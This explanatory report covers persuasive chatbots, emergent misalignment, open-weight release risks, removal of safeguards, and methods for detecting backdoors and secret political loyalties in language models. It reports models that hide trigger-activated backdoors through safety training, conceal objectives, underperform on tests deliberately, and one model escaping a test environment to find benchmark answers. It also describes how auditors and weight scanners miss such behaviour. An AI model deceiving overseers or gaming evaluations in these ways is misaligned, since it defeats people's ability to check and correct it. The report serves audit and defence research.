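What counts as a good answer from a persuasive chatbot depends on how people react, so nobody can write down the correct answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, measured those reactions in three experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model was instructed to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. For one model, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month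 later.

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. Ordinary fine-tuning on the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no clear difference. The second method trained a reward model on 56,283 further conversations to predict how far a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies and the reward model selected one. This raised the average effect of two open-weight models by 2.3 percentage points. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, which put it level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across all the methods, post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent.

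A small open model thus matched a frontier model of the previous year, but only with the help of a reward model that was itself a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. Somebody with only Llama on a laptop could not have repeated the experiment. Tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants also cost far more than the computing. The reward model added much less to frontier models, about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their possible replies were so similar that it had less to choose from.

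An instruction in the prompt was much cheaper and about as effective. Telling models to support their case with facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Ten times as much pretraining compute would add an estimated 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. For persuasion, at least, access to post-training and prompts seems to be more useful than the money for a larger model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

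*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used the same instruction to give information. The model beat randomly chosen people by 8.2 points, and it beat members of the public selected for persuasiveness in a four-round tournament by 5.6 points.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave on subjects unrelated to the training data. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Researchers now call this effect emergent misalignment. According to the summary of the original figures in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.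 The lower figure better indicates how common the problem was.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same code but changed the request, so that the user asked for insecure examples for a security course. Most of the misconduct disappeared, so the code itself can't be the cause. In the first dataset, the assistant gave people dangerous code without telling them, and the model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would do this.

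Other kinds of bad advice have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and made the model less honest on a separate test. The misaligned behaviour is also hard to predict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, and found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may misbehave in quite different ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies a good deal between questions, though the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will become misaligned.

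Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models to misbehave and then to behave well again. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but its strength depended heavily on superficial features of the data. In earlier research, a little good data had seemed to repair a misaligned model quickly, but most of that rapid recovery vanished when Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. The effect is therefore real, but the percentage of misaligned answers found with one dataset is a poor guide to the percentage with another, and a customer shouldn't count on an easy repair.

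The 2026 paper on personas offers an explanation. As a model processes text, each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. The researchers found a small component of these activations that was common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training data and was present before any fine-tuning. Removing it throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. A model presumably learns to imitate the many villains and swindlers in its pretraining text, and examples of sabotage make that character more active.

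If this is right, fine-tuning needs few examples for the same reason that it is imprecise. Six thousand examples are far too few to teach a model what a malicious person would say about dictators, crime and marriage, but they are enough to strengthen a character the model has already learned, along with all of that character's opinions. Kutasov and colleagues' results with Claude can be read as the benign version of this effect, since training on a small set of thoughtful advice improved the model's conduct in situations the advice didn't cover.

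The arithmetic of a single layer also makes changes spread. Suppose that a training example sends the list of numbers x into a layer, and that g measures how the penalty depends on each of the layer's outputs. A basic training step with step size η changes the matrix by

ΔW = −η g xᵀ

For some other input x′, the layer's output then changes by

ΔW x′ = −η g (x · x′)

The last factor, x · x′, measures how much the two inputs overlap. If a question about a neighbouring country overlaps with the training question about Ruritania 80 per cent as much as the training question overlaps with itself, the layer's output for the new question moves 80 per cent as far as its output for the training question. A real model has many layers with other operations between them, so this calculation doesn't predict how far an opinion will spread. But it does show that nothing in a training step automatically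 confines its effects to the subject of the training question.

Someone who wants a narrower change can add examples of what should stay the same, such as neutral answers about the neighbouring country. This works only for subjects they think of, and few people fine-tuning a model on computer code would think to include examples about dictators.

### Hosted fine-tuning in 2026

According to the Stanford HAI brief, six large companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, sold hosted fine-tuning or had announced plans to in January 2024. OpenAI is now leaving this business. Its September 2026 price list includes fine-tuning for models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but not for any GPT-5 or GPT-6 model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in January, so an existing customer who fine-tunes one now will be able to use it for only a few weeks.

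Google still offers fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Thinking Machines offers it for more than 20 open-weight models from American and Chinese developers, including its own. Customers of self-serve platforms can therefore fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro for a few hundred dollars, but they can't fine-tune OpenAI's best models.

A provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer can check both the training data and the finished model. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, its Azure cloud service first scans the training data and fails the job if it finds too much harmful content. It then tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can use it. OpenAI also tests customers' models, but its checks have sometimes gone wrong. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that a model had failed the checks although an earlier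 one trained on the same data had passed. OpenAI replied that it had released an update to stop this from happening again.

Automated audits catch some of the deliberate abuse. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that examines a fine-tuning job and its result. The agent detected 56.2 per cent of the harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 100 out of 100,000 jobs were malicious, it would catch 56 and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one in 19 flagged jobs would be malicious. The agent also had difficulty with customers who slightly weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and they are probably much more common than attackers.

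None of these checks is meant to stop political influence. The categories in Microsoft's sample error message are hate and fairness, self-harm, and violence. A dataset of polite answers that describe Ruritania as an exemplary democracy would contain nothing in those categories.

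## What changes when the weights are released

Microsoft and OpenAI can check a customer's fine-tuning job because it runs on their machines. When someone downloads a model and trains it on their own hardware, the developer has no such check and may never know about it.

### What the developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, control access or recall the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, adds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the developer also can no longer improve safeguards for all users when people find weaknesses in them.

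Controlling access is most valuable when a model can do something new and dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software exploits without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. A developer that plans to publish its weights could give defenders a similar head start, but only until the day of publication.

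Anyone running a released model can leave out its external filters, so the only safeguards left are the refusals trained into the weights. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but government testers got similar results with other open models. AISI encountered only occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its joint report with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not prevent the model from attempting offensive operations.

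Some of this weakness is the developers' choice, since they could train an open-weight model to refuse much more. But CAISI points out that people who host a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust.

After a model's weights are released, updates reach only the holders who install them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro made false claims 8.3 per cent of the time on the company's own stress test, down from 23.4 per cent for its predecessor, K3, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A business that still runs K3 does not get this improvement. K3 also drew scrutiny in August, after it escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. The weights were already public by then, so Moonshot could correct the fault in a later model but not in the copies people had already downloaded.

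Users gain much of what the developer loses. AISI notes that this includes a dependable base that no provider can change or retire. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes people whom large companies have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that works on a phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and so has an interest in choosing attractive cases, but it is hard to see how a closed service would have met either need.

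Releasing the weights also helps attackers. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use the same capabilities to secure their systems. But Firefox's defenders have to get each fix to every user, because an attacker can target anyone who doesn't have it yet.

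### Who can run the largest models

A copy of the weights is of little use without a machine that can load them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Holders can save memory by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8, usually with some loss of accuracy:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A typical server for this work has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each:

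8 × 141 gigabytes = 1,128 gigabytes

The weights alone exceed that by 272 gigabytes, and the machine also needs memory for the conversations it is processing, so the practical minimum is two servers. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier for DeepSeek's hardware, their 16 chips would cost $480,000. Renting them at a hypothetical $3 per chip per hour would cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 for a year of continuous use.

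*Kimi K3* reports that the model uses 104 billion weights for each token. Using only some of the weights saves a great deal of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different ones. Somebody could keep the file on a disk and load weights as needed, but the model would then have to read up to 52 gigabytes for each token. A disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second takes more than seven seconds to supply that much, so an answer of 500 tokens could take an hour.

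The same arithmetic gives very different results for smaller models.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Smallest practical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 gigabytes | A laptop with 32 gigabytes |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 58.5 gigabytes | One 141-gigabyte chip |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 gigabytes | Three or four such chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | Two servers with eight such chips each |

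The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* cites a Reuters report that most users are unlikely to run K3 themselves because of the hardware cost. They can instead pay a company to run it. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, roughly half the price of some American competitors. The host can monitor and filter customers' requests, much as the provider of a closed model can. But customers can change hosts and keep the same model, and an attacker can look for a careless host or rent servers and run the model directly.

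A person can run a model such as Gemma 4 31B, which Google released in April 2026, on their own laptop without a host, and nobody else sees what they do with it. Models that run on a laptop are up to a year behind the frontier in performance, according to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill. It matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks against whole networks, but AISI regards those results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. AISI also warned that the narrower gap did not show whether open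 models would soon repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

In a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 real software flaws, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, control over what the target program runs, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's range, though the two groups used different tests.

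The gap in general ability looks smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it using an index that combines several benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates fall between 93 and 177 days. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

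Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but by eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. Raschka also notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

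A ministry or a newspaper seldom has reason to reject an open model for being a few months behind the best closed models. AISI treats this delay as preparation time for people who defend computer systems, since the closed models give them some warning of what anyone may soon be able to download.

### Governments that build on other people's weights

In January 2026, the CNAS index of government-backed AI projects listed 50 efforts to build language models, of which 40 disclosed their method. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that 17 of these 40 started from scratch, 19 used an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. So 23 relied at least partly on weights that someone else had trained.

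The projects named 36 base models in total, as several used more than one. Meta's Llama accounted for 14, models from the French company Mistral for 7, Google's Gemma for 6, Alibaba's Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's speech model Whisper for 3. Only one project used Qwen before 2025, but one more did in each quarter of that year. These included K2-Think, a prominent model from the United Arab Emirates. By mid-2026, CNAS counted Chinese base models in use in six countries.

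Released weights are attractive partly because adapting them costs less than training a frontier model. Taiwan spent $7.4 million on its TAIDE models, according to Lawfare, by fine-tuning Llama 2 and Llama 3 on local data in traditional Chinese. That is less than a fifth of the hardware and energy cost of GPT-4's final training run, and no government could have trained a frontier model for that amount.

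Taiwan can keep using the weights it has, whatever Meta decides, but it has no right to Meta's next model. Meta's head of AI has said that its newer model, Muse Spark, is not suitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach to Qwen. Chatham House concludes that middle powers are significantly better off relying on foreign open models than on foreign closed ones, but may still be dependent.

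Chavez found that 43 of the 50 government projects had released their weights in some form or announced that they would, so a bias in Llama or Qwen could spread through these projects to others who use their models.

### Whether the first developer's slant persists

The best-known attempt to remove a developer's political line from a model is R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity, an American AI search company, published in February 2025. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and the company trained the model to answer 40,000 user prompts on them in several languages. When asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original model repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan, while the new version discussed the economic risks. In Perplexity's own tests on more than 1,000 examples, the model largely stopped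 evading these topics and reasoned about as well as before.

Later tests make this success look less complete. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues searched for subjects that models refuse to discuss. They tested a smaller version of R1 1776, built on Llama, which has 70 billion weights. It answered freely in its ordinary form, but when they compressed it by storing the weights less precisely, it again gave some refusals that matched the Chinese Communist Party's line.

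Rounding may explain why. Suppose retraining moves a weight from 0.300 to 0.304, but the compressed format can only store multiples of 0.02. Both values become 0.30, so compression erases the change. Across the billions of weights in a real model, rounding enlarges some changes and erases others, but a retrained behaviour that depends on many small changes could be more fragile than what the model learned earlier. Rager and colleagues did not run this test on the full-size R1, which might behave differently. Still, most people who run a large model on affordable hardware use a compressed version, so a ministry should test the exact version it plans to use.

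Another company, Multiverse Computing of Spain, announced a smaller version of R1 without Chinese censorship in November 2025. It had tested the model with about 25 questions on restricted subjects, using GPT-5 as the judge. In *MIT Technology Review*, Thomas Cao, a political scientist at Tufts University, doubted that so few questions could show that a model was free of censorship, because the Chinese government's controls affect every stage from data collection onwards.

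Both companies could measure refusals because a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square is easy to recognise, but a slant is harder to find. Waight and colleagues found one even in the Chinese answers of American models, which had no censorship to remove. Retraining on a list of 300 topics may not change how a model describes a subject outside the list. The House committees were therefore right that adopting a model can mean adopting some of its maker's influence, but R1 1776 is good evidence that a capable company can remove the most visible part. Perplexity also had to decide what a good answer about Taiwan looks like, so its version reflects some of Perplexity's judgement.

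### Refusals after tampering

Perplexity's aim was to remove censorship, but the same kind of training can also remove safeguards. A developer that wants its model to keep refusing dangerous requests therefore can't easily permit one and prevent the other.

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make a model's refusals withstand tampering, but they usually tested each one against attacks they chose themselves. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Some represented deliberate attacks, and others represented a well-meaning customer who accidentally weakens the refusals by fine-tuning the model. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added a defence.

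For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that did most harm, as a determined attacker would. They excluded results in which the model lost more than 10 per cent of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost much of its ability poses little danger. A grading system scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether they were compliant, specific and convincing. For every model, including the five with defences, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74.

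Papers on defences often reported that a model could withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when other teams tested such defences, the best withstood only several hundred. The search over settings helps explain the gap, because a defence may hold against the settings its inventors tried but fail against slightly different ones.

Most of the models in the comparison had at most 8 billion weights, though Hossain and colleagues extended it to models with 32 and 70 billion. Their score measures how willing and convincing a model is, rather than whether its advice would work. Ordinary post-training did not reliably protect models from tampering. It seemed to make one family of models more resistant and another less.

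### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses still has the dangerous knowledge in its weights, so a developer can try to prevent it from learning that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out documents on subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining data. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation, and the models did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data.

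The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences could withstand. That much training would still cost only $132 at the $0.44 per million tokens that Thinking Machines charges for a model of similar size. The greater obstacle for an attacker is probably finding a large amount of relevant text and knowing which parts to trust.

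*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that more selective filtering can work better. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for an unwanted subject, and removed individual tokens about it rather than whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although frontier models are more than a thousand times larger.

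O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. The developer of a closed model can control the search tool, but anyone who holds an open model can choose their own.

It also suits some subjects better than others. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for K3. The cuts therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement:

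(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 0.17

Part of the reason may be that Moonshot acted late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was already there. But finding flaws in software also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying hard to improve. A developer that wants to sell a good coding assistant can leave out most of virology but not programming.

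### OpenAI's worst-case test and marginal risk

If refusals can be removed and filtering is incomplete, a developer can try to estimate before release how much harm the model could do. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues acted as a well-funded attacker and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

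Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but this was a much harder test than checking whether the unmodified model refuses harmful requests. The results apply to the training methods and tools of mid-2025, and the weights will still be available to people who have better ones.

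OpenAI's comparison with other open models is an argument from marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had set out this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), where they proposed judging a release by the harm it enables beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and books. If an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding this one prevents no harm and denies other people its benefits.

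The argument from marginal risk is sound for a single release, but it can justify a long series of releases that no one would have approved together. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success, and five developers in turn publish models that each add three percentage points. The attacker's chance rises to 25 per cent, even though each developer can truthfully describe the marginal risk of its own release as small.

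Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how fast the baseline can move. Constantin reports that Moonshot made its cuts so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on the test of software flaws, below the 85.7 per cent that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash had already scored. The version without cuts would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash. Moonshot met its own standard even though K3.1 Pro solved well over twice as many of the tasks as the model it had released three months earlier. Under such a standard, how much a developer may release depends on what the least cautious developer has already released.

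## Whether outsiders can detect an altered model

Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, or a stranger's fine-tuned copy of it, has to decide whether to trust the file. Moonshot announced the cuts it made to the model's training, but another developer, or the stranger, might change a model without telling anyone.

An open slant does less harm than a hidden one. If a Ruritanian party runs a chatbot under its own name, readers can avoid it or allow for its politics, and opponents can respond. If the party secretly builds the same slant into a general chatbot, users will take its answers as neutral. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, think that public scrutiny, market pressure and governance may be able to deal with a loyalty that a developer documents. They call for technical defences because none of these works against a secret loyalty.

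Detection can mean noticing that a model is biased in one direction, finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger, or proving who caused a change. Someone who can do one of these may not be able to do the others.

### Noticing a general lean

In a behavioural audit, auditors ask the same questions many times while changing one condition, such as the language, the model or the date. Each comparison rules out only some of the possible explanations for the answers.

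Waight and colleagues compared Chinese and English answers from the same model. The weights were the same, so the gap had to come from how the model responds to each language. But this comparison misses a slant that is equally strong in every language. Comparing different models, as Convovo did with GPT and Grok, can reveal that kind of slant, though no model is a neutral baseline. If all the models learned the same opinion from the same web pages, comparing them will not reveal it.

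Comparisons of a model's answers over time come closest to showing what caused a change. Grok's answers to the New York Times' survey questions shifted within days, too quickly for pretraining, so the change must have come from the system prompt, the search tool or a post-training update. The timing doesn't show whether anyone intended each shift, and some went against Musk's stated wishes.

Small leans also take a lot of questions to detect. Suppose a model favours Ruritania's government in 50 per cent of its answers one month and 55 per cent the next. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs about this many independent answers each month:

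(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

If the developer of a closed model has retired the older version, the tester can't go back and ask more.

### Looking for a backdoor with questions

Testers can detect a slant by asking repeated questions, because it affects ordinary answers, but they can detect a backdoor only if they guess its trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a million a second would take about four years.

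The classic study of such behaviour is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to misbehave only when a trigger was present, then applied the usual safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived this and even adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause misbehaviour and train the model against them. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger better, so that it seemed safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

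Researchers have since found partial defences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a sleeper agent's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. The classifiers scored above 99 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Such a classifier can give a warning once the trigger arrives, but it doesn't show a buyer in advance what the trigger is.

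In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether human auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. In another contest in 2025, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

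People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways and gave the agent the resulting 56 versions to investigate. The agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. The table shows how often at least one guess was right. In the middle three rows, a second model helped the agent by writing many varied prompts.

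| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success | What the tester must control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 per cent | Questions and system prompt |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 51.6 per cent | The first words of the answer |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2 per cent | The raw format of the input |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0 per cent | The raw format of the input |
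| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3 per cent | The weights |

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that their agent did best without looking inside the model. Outsiders may still lose a lot when the weights stay closed, because a closed service may accept only ordinary chat, whereas anyone who runs an open-weight model can use every method in the table. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since a real auditor has no answer key to show which one is right. A stronger agent, however, might use the tools better.

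The agent's success depended heavily on the behaviour and on how the researchers had trained the model to show it. Using chat alone, the agent noticed an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. It noticed one model's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts, because the model expressed that hostility only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, the agent noticed it in 8 of 16. A political slant that affects a single subject could be just as easy to miss.

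### Loyalty to one person

One of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a narrower, more dangerous loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views, but only if this would help one particular politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of suitable conversations, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

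They then tried five fixed ways of questioning the models, with 30 answers for each combination of method, model and level of prior knowledge. None revealed the loyalty until the auditors knew the politician's name, even when they already knew the circumstances in which the model would misbehave. With the name, the methods worked between 0 and 17 per cent of the time. Thirty answers is a small sample, and a method that really worked 9.5 per cent of the time would still fail in all 30 about once in 20 tries:

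(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

An automated auditor that held longer conversations did little better. When it was told everything, it got the three altered models to show the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before it was altered, so an answer that favours a politician does not prove that somebody trained the model to be loyal.

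Lamerton and Roger addressed this by running the same test with other names. In one version, the medium-sized model gave loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for the intended politician and 4 to 8 per cent for four others. An auditor could do the same with Ruritania's president and the leaders of neighbouring countries. This would show that the model treats the president differently, but the reason might simply be that he has more admirers on the web.

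The method also requires a list of suspects. With 200 politicians, 50 sets of circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive for even a moderately long list. A government agency could perhaps afford it, but the search would work only if the list included the right name and circumstances.

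In January 2026, Forethought guessed in a rough research note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, that question-based audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. Lamerton and Roger's results, published in May, are less encouraging, at least for narrow loyalties. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it is still an open question whether anyone can use current methods to build a broader loyalty, where the model itself judges when and how to help its patron.

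Outsiders who can read the training data have a better chance of detecting an altered model. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven rated highest were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three rated highest was, which would still be enough to prompt a closer look. But Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass this kind of screening. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, so testing only the suspicious part may be misleading. Few outsiders can run any of these checks, because most developers keep their training data private.

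### Scanning the weights

Anyone with the weights can search for a backdoor without guessing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on a model's tendency to memorise the examples that planted its backdoor. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases and measures how each one affects the model. A trigger draws an unusual amount of the model's attention, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and can make the model's output much less varied. An incomplete trigger often works, so the scanner doesn't need the exact phrase.

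The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed response to their trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare, since a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would still raise none in a sample that size about one time in 18. Backdoors with more varied effects or less definite triggers are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

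A buyer who has the original model can also look at what fine-tuning changed. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, subtracted the original weights from the new ones and had a program produce a one-page list of the words the change affected most. A language model then compared this list with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The backdoor made computer code contact a different web address from the one the user had asked for.

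The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2 per cent. When the description allowed the new address, it flagged only one of the 47, so it was taking the purpose of the fine-tuning into account. But it found none of the 48 backdoors that Bulut added with LoRA, a cheap method that many customers use. It found 41 of the 48 after a program ran both models on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that had become more likely. The tests used a model with 270 million weights, about a ten-thousandth of Kimi K3's size.

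In some small models, the trigger can be read from the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified a word or part of a word from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect model. Attackers who knew the method could defeat it, in one case without weakening their backdoor. Khilar also cites earlier work in which a different kind of weight scan had a perfect score on models with 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.65 on models with 7 billion, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5.

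Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain networks so well that no efficient test of the weights will find it, provided that some mathematical problems are as hard as believed. The proofs that Khilar reviews concern attackers who construct the weights directly, in networks unlike today's chatbots. A backdoor that comes from poisoned training data may be easier to find, because the model must be able to learn it from examples.

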